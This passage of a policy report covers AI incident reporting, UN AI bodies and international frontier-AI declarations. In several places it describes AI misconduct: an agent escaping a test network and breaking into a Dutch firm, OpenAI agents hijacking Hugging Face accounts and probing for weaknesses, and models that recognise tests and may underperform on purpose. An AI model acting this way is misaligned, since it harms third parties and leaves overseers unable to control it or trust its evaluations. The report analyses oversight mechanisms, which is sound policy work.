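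In California, the governor's office has recommended wider incident reporting, and Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill in December that would require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents of this kind. The bill would also lower the law's casualty threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one.

### From detection to public summary

An incident report has to go through several people or organizations before another country can learn from it, and the Dutch break-in shows where it could be delayed or stopped.

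Someone must notice an incident before it can be reported. In this case the developer's engineers noticed it, but the Dutch firm might have seen the strange login earlier without knowing that an AI agent was behind it. The Code therefore asks providers to check police reports, news, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report incidents to them directly.

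The company then makes the first decision about how to classify the incident, because it has the logs and the law requires it to. Officials can object only after hearing about the incident, so if the company classifies it as a harmless test failure, they may never review that decision.

Incident reports need a confidential channel. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* offers a secure portal where developers and the public can file reports. California exempts these reports from public records requests. In Europe, a developer would report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to a national authority.

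Sharing between countries is the weakest part of incident reporting. SB 53 lets California's officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't list foreign governments or international bodies as recipients. Even if the company had voluntarily told California about the break-in, California would have no express power to warn the Netherlands, where the victim is. Officials would have to go through the federal government or ask the company to tell the Dutch authorities.

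Finally, the public should learn something about these incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce its first summary, which will combine the reports and remove names, by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary may be very short if few events meet the state's threshold, which would not be evidence that little went wrong.

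### Why reports go missing

Companies fear that sharing incident reports will expose trade secrets, because a useful report may describe how a model was trained or tested. California's officials must "strongly consider" the risk to such secrets before passing on a report. Even the versions sent to legislators may have passages removed (CalMatters, 2025). Such redactions can deprive other governments of the most useful information, because the root cause of an incident is often commercially sensitive.

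Security is a stronger reason for secrecy. A report on the Dutch break-in would explain how an agent got out of a test network, and an attacker could use it until every company with a similar network had closed the gap. But those companies also most need to read the report. The sensible compromise is to send technical details quickly to the few people who can fix the problem and publish them later.

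Liability also discourages candour, because a company that expects lawsuits may find it cheaper not to report an incident. California's attorney general opened an investigation into OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and later served a subpoena for more details, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The investigation was reasonable, but other companies will have noticed it. SB 53 gives developers no immunity for what they report. The fine for a large developer that fails to report an incident is at most $1 million, which is always less than 0.2% of its annual revenue, because the law counts only developers with revenue above $500 million as large. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no civil penalty under the law.

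Some evidence suggests that AI companies often keep serious incidents private. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, other AI companies disclosed worrying events of their own (ABC News, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, 2026). Some of these might have stayed private if OpenAI had not gone first. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A stricter law would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so the request may be self-interested as well as sincere.

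Employees can fill some of the gaps, but SB 53 protects only some of the people who might speak up. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that outside organisations that evaluate models get no protection from retaliation, and that it is unclear what will happen after the state receives a report.

Near misses are the hardest problem in incident reporting, and the Hugging Face case shows why they matter. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked user accounts on the platform and probed it for weaknesses as early as May, nearly two months before the main breach. If someone had spotted and reported the probing then, Hugging Face and OpenAI would have had weeks to prepare.

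However, a duty to report every near miss could overwhelm the officials who receive the reports. If developers filed 20,000 reports a year and officials spent two hours on each, the work would take 40,000 hours, or about 24 full-time staff, and most of the reports would probably describe trivial events. Singer and colleagues therefore treat the triage of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages risk. One possible rule would require developers to file an individual report whenever an agent reaches a system they do not control, and a quarterly count of everything else. Under this rule, both the May probing and the Dutch break-in would have required individual reports, and nobody would have had to predict how bad either might have become.

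### Lessons from aviation and computer security

Other industries have dealt with some of these obstacles. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and considers choices such as whether a regulator or another agency should receive the reports.

Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes and near misses in confidence to NASA, which, unlike the aviation regulator, has no power to punish them. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing what they have learned. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

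AI incident reporting could copy aviation's separation between the body that learns from reports and the body that punishes, but anonymity would be harder to achieve. Many thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft on similar routes, while only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an account of an unusual agent escaping from an unusual test might identify the company even without its name. Aviation reporting also protects individuals, whereas the duties in the EU and California fall on companies. Letting engineers report in confidence would be closer to the aviation model and would give officials a check on what the companies file. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) favour a similar combination, with mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting in one system.

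Computer security offers a better model for sharing across borders. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted large parts of the internet, and the people affected had no organised way to respond together. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) describes how separate response teams then formed around particular networks, sectors and countries, rather than the new CERT Coordination Center becoming a world authority. In 1990 these teams gained a common body, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), through which government, company and university teams exchange information.

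FIRST also maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a simple set of labels for sharing information. The sender marks a message red if only the named recipients may see it, amber if they may share it within their organisation and with its clients, green if it may circulate in the wider security community, and clear if anyone may publish it. Governments could adopt these labels for AI incidents almost unchanged. In the invented case, the stolen password would be red and the description of the gap in the test network would be amber. A general warning to check such networks could be green.

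Komaitis acknowledges that the comparison has limits, describing AI's technical infrastructure as far more concentrated. The victim of a computer attack usually has its own logs, and its response team can investigate without the attacker's help. After an AI incident, the developer may hold the only record of what the agent was trying to do. A network of national teams could share what it knew, but at least one member would still need the legal power to obtain the developer's evidence.

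### Starting inside existing forums

No government or forum appears to have published results from a cross-border trial of AI incident sharing in 2026, so there are no figures for how quickly a warning would pass between countries or how often two countries would classify an event the same way. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) records support for rapid alerts, but its signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

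Existing institutions could run a first trial. The OECD already has the reporting form, and it has experience pooling safety information from national authorities through its recalls portal, which carries notices from 47 jurisdictions. The testing network has staff who can read an agent's logs. A few willing governments could each name a contact point and add the date, country, model and developer to the OECD's mandatory items. They could begin with invented events like the Dutch break-in, which contain no trade secrets and expose nobody to a lawsuit.

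Each country would separately assess the same invented events, deciding whether its rules required a report, how serious each event was and whom it would warn. Comparing the answers would reveal disagreements that shared definitions can hide. The exercise would not test whether companies would report real events, so governments would then need to exchange real reports, probably starting with events that the developer has already made public. Before exchanging confidential reports filed in California, they would need a lawful way to send the information abroad.

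## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue

A trial of incident sharing among OECD members and the testing network would leave out most of the world's governments, although people in their countries use the same models. The UN is the only forum that includes all of these governments. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess AI research and a yearly Global Dialogue where governments, companies and civil society discuss AI policy. Like the other forums, neither body can inspect a developer or demand its records.

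### What the General Assembly created

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the four-page founding document for both bodies, provides for a panel of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General had to hold an open call and recommend all 40 members, and the Assembly then appointed them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees cannot serve, and members must keep disclosing any conflicts of interest.

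The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. According to Inquirer, the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, but the United States complained of the "nontransparent way" the UN had picked the panel. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and 34 other countries, including Iran, Israel and Russia, have one each. The members' terms run until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

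The panel must produce one report a year and may add shorter thematic briefs. It may not prescribe policy or consider military AI. Its remit is to synthesise and analyse existing research, which limits its use for monitoring more than those exclusions do. It can consult outside experts, but it can assess only what others have already found and been willing to share.

The Dialogue lasts at most two days a year and takes place alongside another UN meeting. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary afterwards. The summary is their own account, so it does not commit any government to anything.

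The co-chairs of the 2027 session must also consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, which is the closest either body comes to negotiation. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments first promised both bodies. The review will take place during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, and the Assembly may use it to decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

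The Assembly gave neither body a new budget. The Secretary-General has to support them from existing resources, and donors can make voluntary contributions if these are made public. The panel's donors so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

### The panel's first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March 2026 and completed a preliminary report by July, after three days in person and more than 60 online meetings. The members broadly agreed on the text but did not each have to endorse every point. Their first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the UN (2026).

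Much of the preliminary report concerns health, education, jobs and human rights. On monitoring, the panel's main finding is that outsiders know too little. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Some companies now hold back models that exceed their internal risk thresholds, but nobody outside the companies verifies those thresholds. The panel concluded that without the kind of independent testing that medicines and aircraft undergo, confidence in a model's safety depends largely on the developer's goodwill.

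Test results are also becoming harder to trust. Some models can recognise that they are being tested, and could deliberately do badly on tests for dangerous abilities. If a national institute asks a model to plan a break-in to a computer network and the model fails, the testers may be unable to tell from its answers alone whether it lacked the skill or hid it. Researchers have tried training a second program to detect dishonesty from the model's internal activity, but independent testers could use this on a closed model only if the developer gave them much deeper access than customers have.

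The panel also counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes, and found that those who use them rarely measure their real-world effects. Governments will therefore find little research on which forms of oversight work.

The report reviews published work, so little in it was new to specialists. Its value comes mainly from the range of people who agreed to it. Scientists from rival countries, including the United States, China and Russia, broadly accepted that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure them.

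*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The panel still comes close to a recommendation when it calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. As a UN body, the panel is hardly neutral on this question, and it offers no evidence that such a platform would work better than the alternatives.

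### Two other scientific reviews

Governments at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which reviewed this research before the UN panel did. An interim version came out first, followed by a full report in January 2025, according to DSIT's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which Bengio again chaired. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

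The older model for both is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose members are governments. Volunteer scientists write its assessments, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | General Assembly, 2025 | Bletchley summit, 2023 | World Meteorological Organization and UN Environment Programme, 1988 |
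| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Climate science, impacts and responses |
| Authors | 40 members appointed by the Assembly | More than 100 experts | Hundreds of volunteer scientists |
| Governments' role | Appoint members and hear the findings | Nominate advisers | Approve the summary line by line |
| Timing | Yearly, with extra briefs | About yearly so far | Full assessment every five to seven years, with special reports between |

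The two AI reviews overlap a good deal. The UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for one of its central ideas, the "evidence dilemma" that governments waiting for clear evidence of a risk may get it too late to act. The reviews also share a chair and many sources, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. But the UN panel covers more topics, including languages, children and the economy, and it answers to a body in which every state has a vote.

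Line-by-line approval slows the IPCC down and lets governments soften the wording, but it also makes the findings hard for them to disown later. The UN's AI panel was able to report within months because its members settled the content themselves, but as a result no government has endorsed the findings.

The IPCC also has far better data. Climate scientists can use public temperature records and satellite measurements, whereas much of the evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies that build them.

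The IPCC does contribute to monitoring in one way, by having its experts write the methods countries use to count their greenhouse gas emissions. Countries in the Paris Agreement have to use these methods in their national reports, which separate teams of experts review. The AI panel could partly copy this role, perhaps with a standard method for counting training compute. It could already publish a brief comparing how the EU and California count compute and what each leaves out. To prescribe one method, it would need a wider mandate, which the Assembly could grant in the 2027 review.

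### The Geneva session

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports representatives of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. CADE reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. Geneva hosted two other large digital meetings that week, which may explain some of the difference.

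The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This means many governments came to the UN mainly for help with computing power, skills and data, so a monitoring proposal will probably need to offer them some of that help.

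The co-chairs saw agreement emerging in four areas, according to the UN digital office's page on their summary, UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI can do much for development if countries weigh the risks and build real capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine who benefits, so poorer countries need sustained investment.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
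- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to meet.

None of these points would commit anyone to test models, report incidents or check what developers declare. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, credit the organisers with bringing in new voices, since more than half of the written submissions came from Asia and Africa. But they argue that researchers and civil society groups have already documented many of the harms discussed in Geneva, and that the Dialogue has no authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They want the UN to separate questions that still need debate from well-established harms, and to press for mandatory disclosure about those harms.

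The United States took part in the Dialogue only at working level, though Aneja and Gupta also regret what they describe as its absence. A White House adviser gave a speech about adoption and economic growth. The US government has the most influence over frontier developers, but it showed little interest in giving the Dialogue more to do.

### Three proposals for the next session

The Dialogue meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science and technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, helped lead the safety discussions in Geneva. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they suggest what the UN should do before the May meeting. They want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. Their requests to the UN are more modest, and they call them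 "no regret" actions.

One proposal is a formal channel between the panel's scientists and the diplomats, who now work on separate tracks. The panel presents its report at the Dialogue, but governments have no duty to respond to it. Climate negotiators had such a channel between 2013 and 2015, when they questioned IPCC authors in a series of meetings about whether limiting warming to 2°C was safe enough. The answers helped to put the 1.5°C goal into the Paris Agreement. For AI, delegates could send the panel written questions before the 2027 consultations. They could ask, for example, which facts in an incident report other countries most need. The panel has said it is ready to take on tasks from member states. Governments might ask loaded questions, so the panel would need the freedom to rewrite or refuse them.

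Bogantes Zamora and Finlay also propose a common baseline for safety, built from existing texts such as the OECD's AI principles, the G7's code of conduct, the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024 and UNESCO's recommendation on ethics. A small country could then write its own rules without first comparing all these texts. However, the texts address different parties and mostly express principles, so a list of what they share might be too vague to test anyone against. A useful baseline would specify what evidence a developer has to produce.

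Their remaining request is for a trust fund to pay for people from poorer countries to take part, like the one that supports the IPCC. The fund would be the easiest proposal to carry out, since the Assembly has already invited donors to pay for travel. If enough donors contributed, it would also make participation less dependent on a few donors' choices from year to year. They also suggest that small groups of countries try out regulatory sandboxes together.

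### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres went further on 23 November at a special summit in Bridgetown, hosted by the UN and Barbados, where he asked for a risk framework within a year. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (allAfrica, 2026), a reprint from the UN's news service, says his outline includes shared safety measures, testing, independent oversight, clear standards, basic transparency requirements and support for countries that could not otherwise implement them. *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, adds that he wanted comparable evaluations and common terms.

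The outline does not specify who would provide the oversight. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, had described the framework a few days earlier as neither a treaty nor regulation. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), he saw it as something countries could use to build their own safety infrastructure. On that reading, national institutes would do the testing and the UN would supply a template. If governments instead took "independent oversight" to mean an international body that checks their companies, far fewer would sign.

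The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome. The summit ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, as Xinhua reports. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that countries could share. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said those present had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Governments would still have to negotiate any framework.

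The timetable is tight. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to take up the idea. One year from the summit is November 2027, after the May Dialogue, the co-chairs' consultations and the opening of the Assembly session that will review the Compact. Governments could plausibly agree on common terms and a short list of transparency requirements by then, but they are much less likely to agree on an oversight body.

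### Whether the UN should do more

Supporters of a larger UN role mainly cite its broad membership. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva session had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. If only the countries that build frontier models write the rules, others may reasonably suspect that the rules protect those countries' companies. When asked whether Barbados should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign model in an emergency, Mottley said it had to be a condition of the sale. A country as small as Barbados has little chance of getting that condition alone, but many buyers asking for it together might succeed. Aneja and Gupta suggest that the Dialogue could help with standards for government purchasing, and these could require suppliers to tell every buyer about serious incidents.

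Broad membership would also reveal failures that a small group would miss. The UN panel describes a translation system that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language spoken by 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Neither country belongs to the testing network. In a brief published just before the Bridgetown summit, the panel stressed that it is valuable for countries to test models in their own languages. Many countries lack the staff to do this or to respond to an attack. Gill said that high-income countries have 500 computer incident response teams, while low-income countries have six.

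Broad membership helps much less with monitoring computing facilities. By the panel's figures, the United States holds 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China holds 15%. A register of training runs that included every other country would cover about a tenth of that computing power, and an agreement between the United States and China would cover the rest. The UN's advantage is therefore greatest for incidents and local testing, where evidence may come from any country.

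Critics also doubt that the UN can move fast enough. Governments promised the panel in September 2024 and received its first report 21 months later. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would have doubled three to five times in those 21 months, or grown 8- to 32-fold. The scientists needed only about three of those months. Governments took most of the time to agree on a mandate and appoint members, and they would face the same delay each time they wanted to change the mandate. A standing mandate with regular updates would avoid some of that delay.

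The need for consensus is a related problem, though critics sometimes overstate it. The Assembly can act by majority, and it appointed the panel despite American objections. But its resolutions on such matters do not bind states, so a majority cannot make an unwilling government open its companies' data centres. Participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised agreed that American engagement would improve any forum's chances. One thought the UN could best serve by coordinating existing institutions and leaving new frameworks to others. National institutes could then do the technical work, which would also answer the complaint that the UN has no testing laboratory of its own. But China is outside the testing network, so the UN would have to bring in Chinese testers separately.

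The panel's lack of access to company data is the hardest objection to answer. More scientists or meetings would not give it the logs and internal test results that it says outsiders need. It could get some of this information indirectly from governments that already have legal powers to collect it. California's first summary of incident reports should appear in time for the panel's next report, and the EU's AI Office could publish similar totals. The Assembly could invite all members with such laws to send the panel figures in a common format. This would not require a new treaty, but the panel would still have to take the figures on trust, and it would learn nothing about developers in countries that do not collect them.

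## Government coalitions and the proposal for a new institution

In September and November 2026, two groups of governments signed declarations on frontier models without waiting for the UN, and Britain announced it would seek a third agreement, the Manchester Compact, during its G20 presidency in 2027. None of these is a treaty, and their value for monitoring depends on exactly what the signatories promised and which governments and companies stayed out.

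### The Call for Control

In mid-September Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly warned about the speed of AI development, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, began contacting other leaders. Støre argued in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. On 21 September he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the text reproduced in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

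The Call's official list at launch has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The other signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The Call is open to new signatories, so another country may have joined overnight, or Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice. At that point the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

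The leaders make three requests, and none has a deadline or legal force.

The signatories first ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. Only a legislature or regulator can make testing mandatory, and the signatories do not promise to do so. The EU already has some of the necessary powers, but most signatories outside it would probably need new laws.

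Second, the leaders ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

The third recommendation is that all UN member states, most of which did not sign, build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Governments could explore this idea for years without adopting it. "Enable verification" is also weaker than "verify", because an institution could write test methods or approve evaluators without ever checking a developer itself.

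Convening states is the least familiar of these functions, and it would need more than the Call provides. Suppose the agreed threshold is the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help, and in March a Californian developer finds that an unreleased model can do this. The institution can call a meeting only if somebody tells it about the finding. California may receive a summary of the company's risk assessment within three months, but state law gives officials no express power to send it abroad. Sharing incident reports would not help, because a test result is not an incident. Other governments might hear nothing until the company released the model in the autumn.

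Under a comparable arrangement, a government that concludes an event may be an international health emergency must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours, and the director-general can then convene a committee of experts. This depends on governments reporting, but they have a binding duty to do so. An AI institution would need a similar duty to report test results, and a shared test so that states did not argue over whether a model had crossed the threshold.

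### The Paris declaration

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. Some of the governments and companies then signed a joint declaration.

The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. The list that the Government of the Netherlands published the next day adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the civil society groups and one company, Japan's Sakana AI. The declaration remained open for signature, which probably explains the extra countries but not the missing company. Nine companies are on both lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs,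 Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

Of the 20 countries that launched the Call, 15, including Germany, are not on the Dutch list. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

The published texts differ by one important word, "verification". The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include it among the areas where participants agreed that results were urgent, but the Canadian version does not. Canada posted its text about an hour before France did, so it may have used an earlier draft. The word appears only in this introductory passage, not in the commitments that follow.

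The first commitment is to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would cover misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control. The signatories give the existing testing network a role in making results comparable. They also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold testing methods, risk assessments and results.

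This is the declaration's most useful promise for monitoring, but the signatories do not define "non-sensitive". The most important results, such as a finding that a model can help someone make a nerve agent, are also the least suitable for publication. If each signatory decides for itself what to withhold, the repository may end up containing mostly methods and reassuring results. The signatories could reduce this problem by recording the model, date and type of risk for every test, even when they keep the result confidential.

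The second commitment concerns responsibility. Signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which means little in a country whose authorities have done neither. Developers then make promises of very different strength:

- They commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, with no stated exceptions.
- They commit to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".
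- They commit to build mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training and internal use, but only for operations "within their control".
- They acknowledge the risk that people will remove the safeguards from open-weight models, without promising any particular action.

A developer that already gives outsiders a week with a finished model could keep the promise without changing anything. The shutdown promise is firmer because it applies to internal models, which outsiders rarely see. It cannot apply to copies of an open-weight model that others have already downloaded.

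In the third commitment, on alerts, the signatories see value in classifying incidents the same way and in sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, AI control incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". This wording could cover near misses, and even the test result in the example above, but the signatories do not promise to report them. Policymakers do commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers, including people who are not employees. Keeping this promise would give outside evaluators more protection in the signatory countries than in California, whose law does not protect them.

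The declaration has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers it too weak. But it has hardly been tested as a source of information. The nine companies could publish their first results in a common format within a few months. If none has done so by mid-2027, CeSIA's criticism will look right.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain did not sign the Call at its launch. Stanciuc reported that in the same week, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement. He may have wanted to avoid committing to an institution that Washington opposed. The Paris declaration mentions no such institution, which would have made it easier for Britain to join. Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway agreed to cooperate on AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's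 *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

On 30 November Burnham said that people must remain able to direct advanced AI. His proposed compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reports that he presented it as a response to technology that could outpace human oversight. Nobody has signed the compact, and the only firm date is that of the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, given in the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). The summit falls just after the one-year deadline that Guterres proposed for a UN framework.

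The proposal has to overcome American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, describes the proposal as a "coalition of the willing".

That phrase and the G20 setting suggest two different agreements. The G20 works by consensus, so its leaders could adopt only a text that both the United States and China accepted. That text would probably support human control in general terms and let each country decide what counts as an independent check. A coalition could agree on specific duties, such as a 72-hour limit for incident alerts, but one or both of the countries where most frontier models are trained might not join. Burnham could pursue both agreements, with a general text for the G20 and a more detailed annex for any country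 that wanted to join. He would then need to start negotiating the annex early in 2027, because a coalition formed only after the G20 talks fail would have little time to settle the details.

### The American position

The United States used its own G20 presidency to set out a different approach. On 2 September, G20 ministers meeting in North Carolina agreed on the Carolina Principles, which emphasise national sovereignty, together with a statement on innovation policy. The statement has six themes, listed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026):

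- pro-innovation policy
- opportunity and prosperity
- technical skills
- intellectual property
- standards
- industry and supply chains

Although safety is not a separate theme, Britain could use the theme on standards to propose a shared way of counting training compute or classifying incidents, because neither needs a new oversight body.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said all 20 countries had agreed, according to Prokerala's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Nineteen days later, the leaders of Australia, Canada and Germany signed the Call for Control. They presumably saw no contradiction, because a state that chooses to join an institution is exercising its sovereignty. American officials appear to mean something stronger by sovereignty, given the campaign against new oversight bodies that Stan described. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against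 G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reports that the US government was divided over AI policy while it urged other countries to follow its lead.

The White House opposes international oversight but has asked for domestic checks on AI. On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration calls all AI "super intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

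| | Call for Control | Paris declaration | Manchester Compact | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | Proposed for 2027 | 29 September 2026 |
| Governments | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Nine countries on the Dutch list of 10 November | None yet | United States |
| Companies | None | Nine on both official lists | None yet | Six have accepted the December deadline |
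| Legally binding | No | No | No agreed text | No |
| Deadlines | None | None | Summit on 27–28 November 2027 | Auditors by 31 December 2026, control standards by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord is the only one of these initiatives with dates for specific tasks. It also includes Google and Meta, which did not join the Paris declaration. But the companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the early audits may follow whatever criteria each company and its auditor choose. An auditor paid by the company it audits may also hesitate to criticise it, a familiar problem in financial auditing.

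Other countries' main concern is who will see the results. If an audit went only to the company and the White House, Canada or Kenya would learn nothing from it about the models that people there use. If the companies published even a short opinion from the auditor, the Paris signatories could put it in their repository. This would not require the United States to join an international body or admit foreign inspectors.

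### China's position

China also endorsed the G20 ministers' statement, but it wants a larger international role than Washington does. At the meeting, Vice Minister of Commerce Jiang Chenghua called for the UN to be the main channel for setting AI standards. He also defended open-source development as a way to narrow the gap between countries, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). Jiang cited President Xi Jinping's speech at the 2026 World AI Conference, in which Xi urged countries to align their development strategies, rules and technical standards and to form a widely accepted governance framework soon.

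In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the Chinese government suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Its stated aims were cooperation on innovation, fairer access to AI and coordination of governance, none of which requires inspecting developers. Many developing countries will find the offer of technology and training attractive, since governments at the UN's Geneva meeting ranked building capacity above safety.

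The Chinese proposal and the Call overlap on standards and access, but verification is central to the Call and not to the aims China announced. Other governments would also have reason to doubt the independence of a body headquartered in Shanghai, just as Beijing would doubt one run from Washington or London. Jiang's preference for the UN suggests that China might find it easier to discuss the Call's institution, which the signatories address to all UN members, than to join one that Western governments had already designed. That preference does not commit China to letting anyone check its developers.

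### One institution, a network or several

The Call implies a reason for a central institution but does not argue for one at length. It warns that AI may develop faster than governments can manage its risks, and it opposes oversight that would widen the gap between countries. A central institution could maintain one set of standards, help countries that have no testing institute, and have clear responsibility for calling a meeting in an emergency. Without that clear responsibility, if ten institutes each see part of a problem, each may assume that another has raised the alarm.

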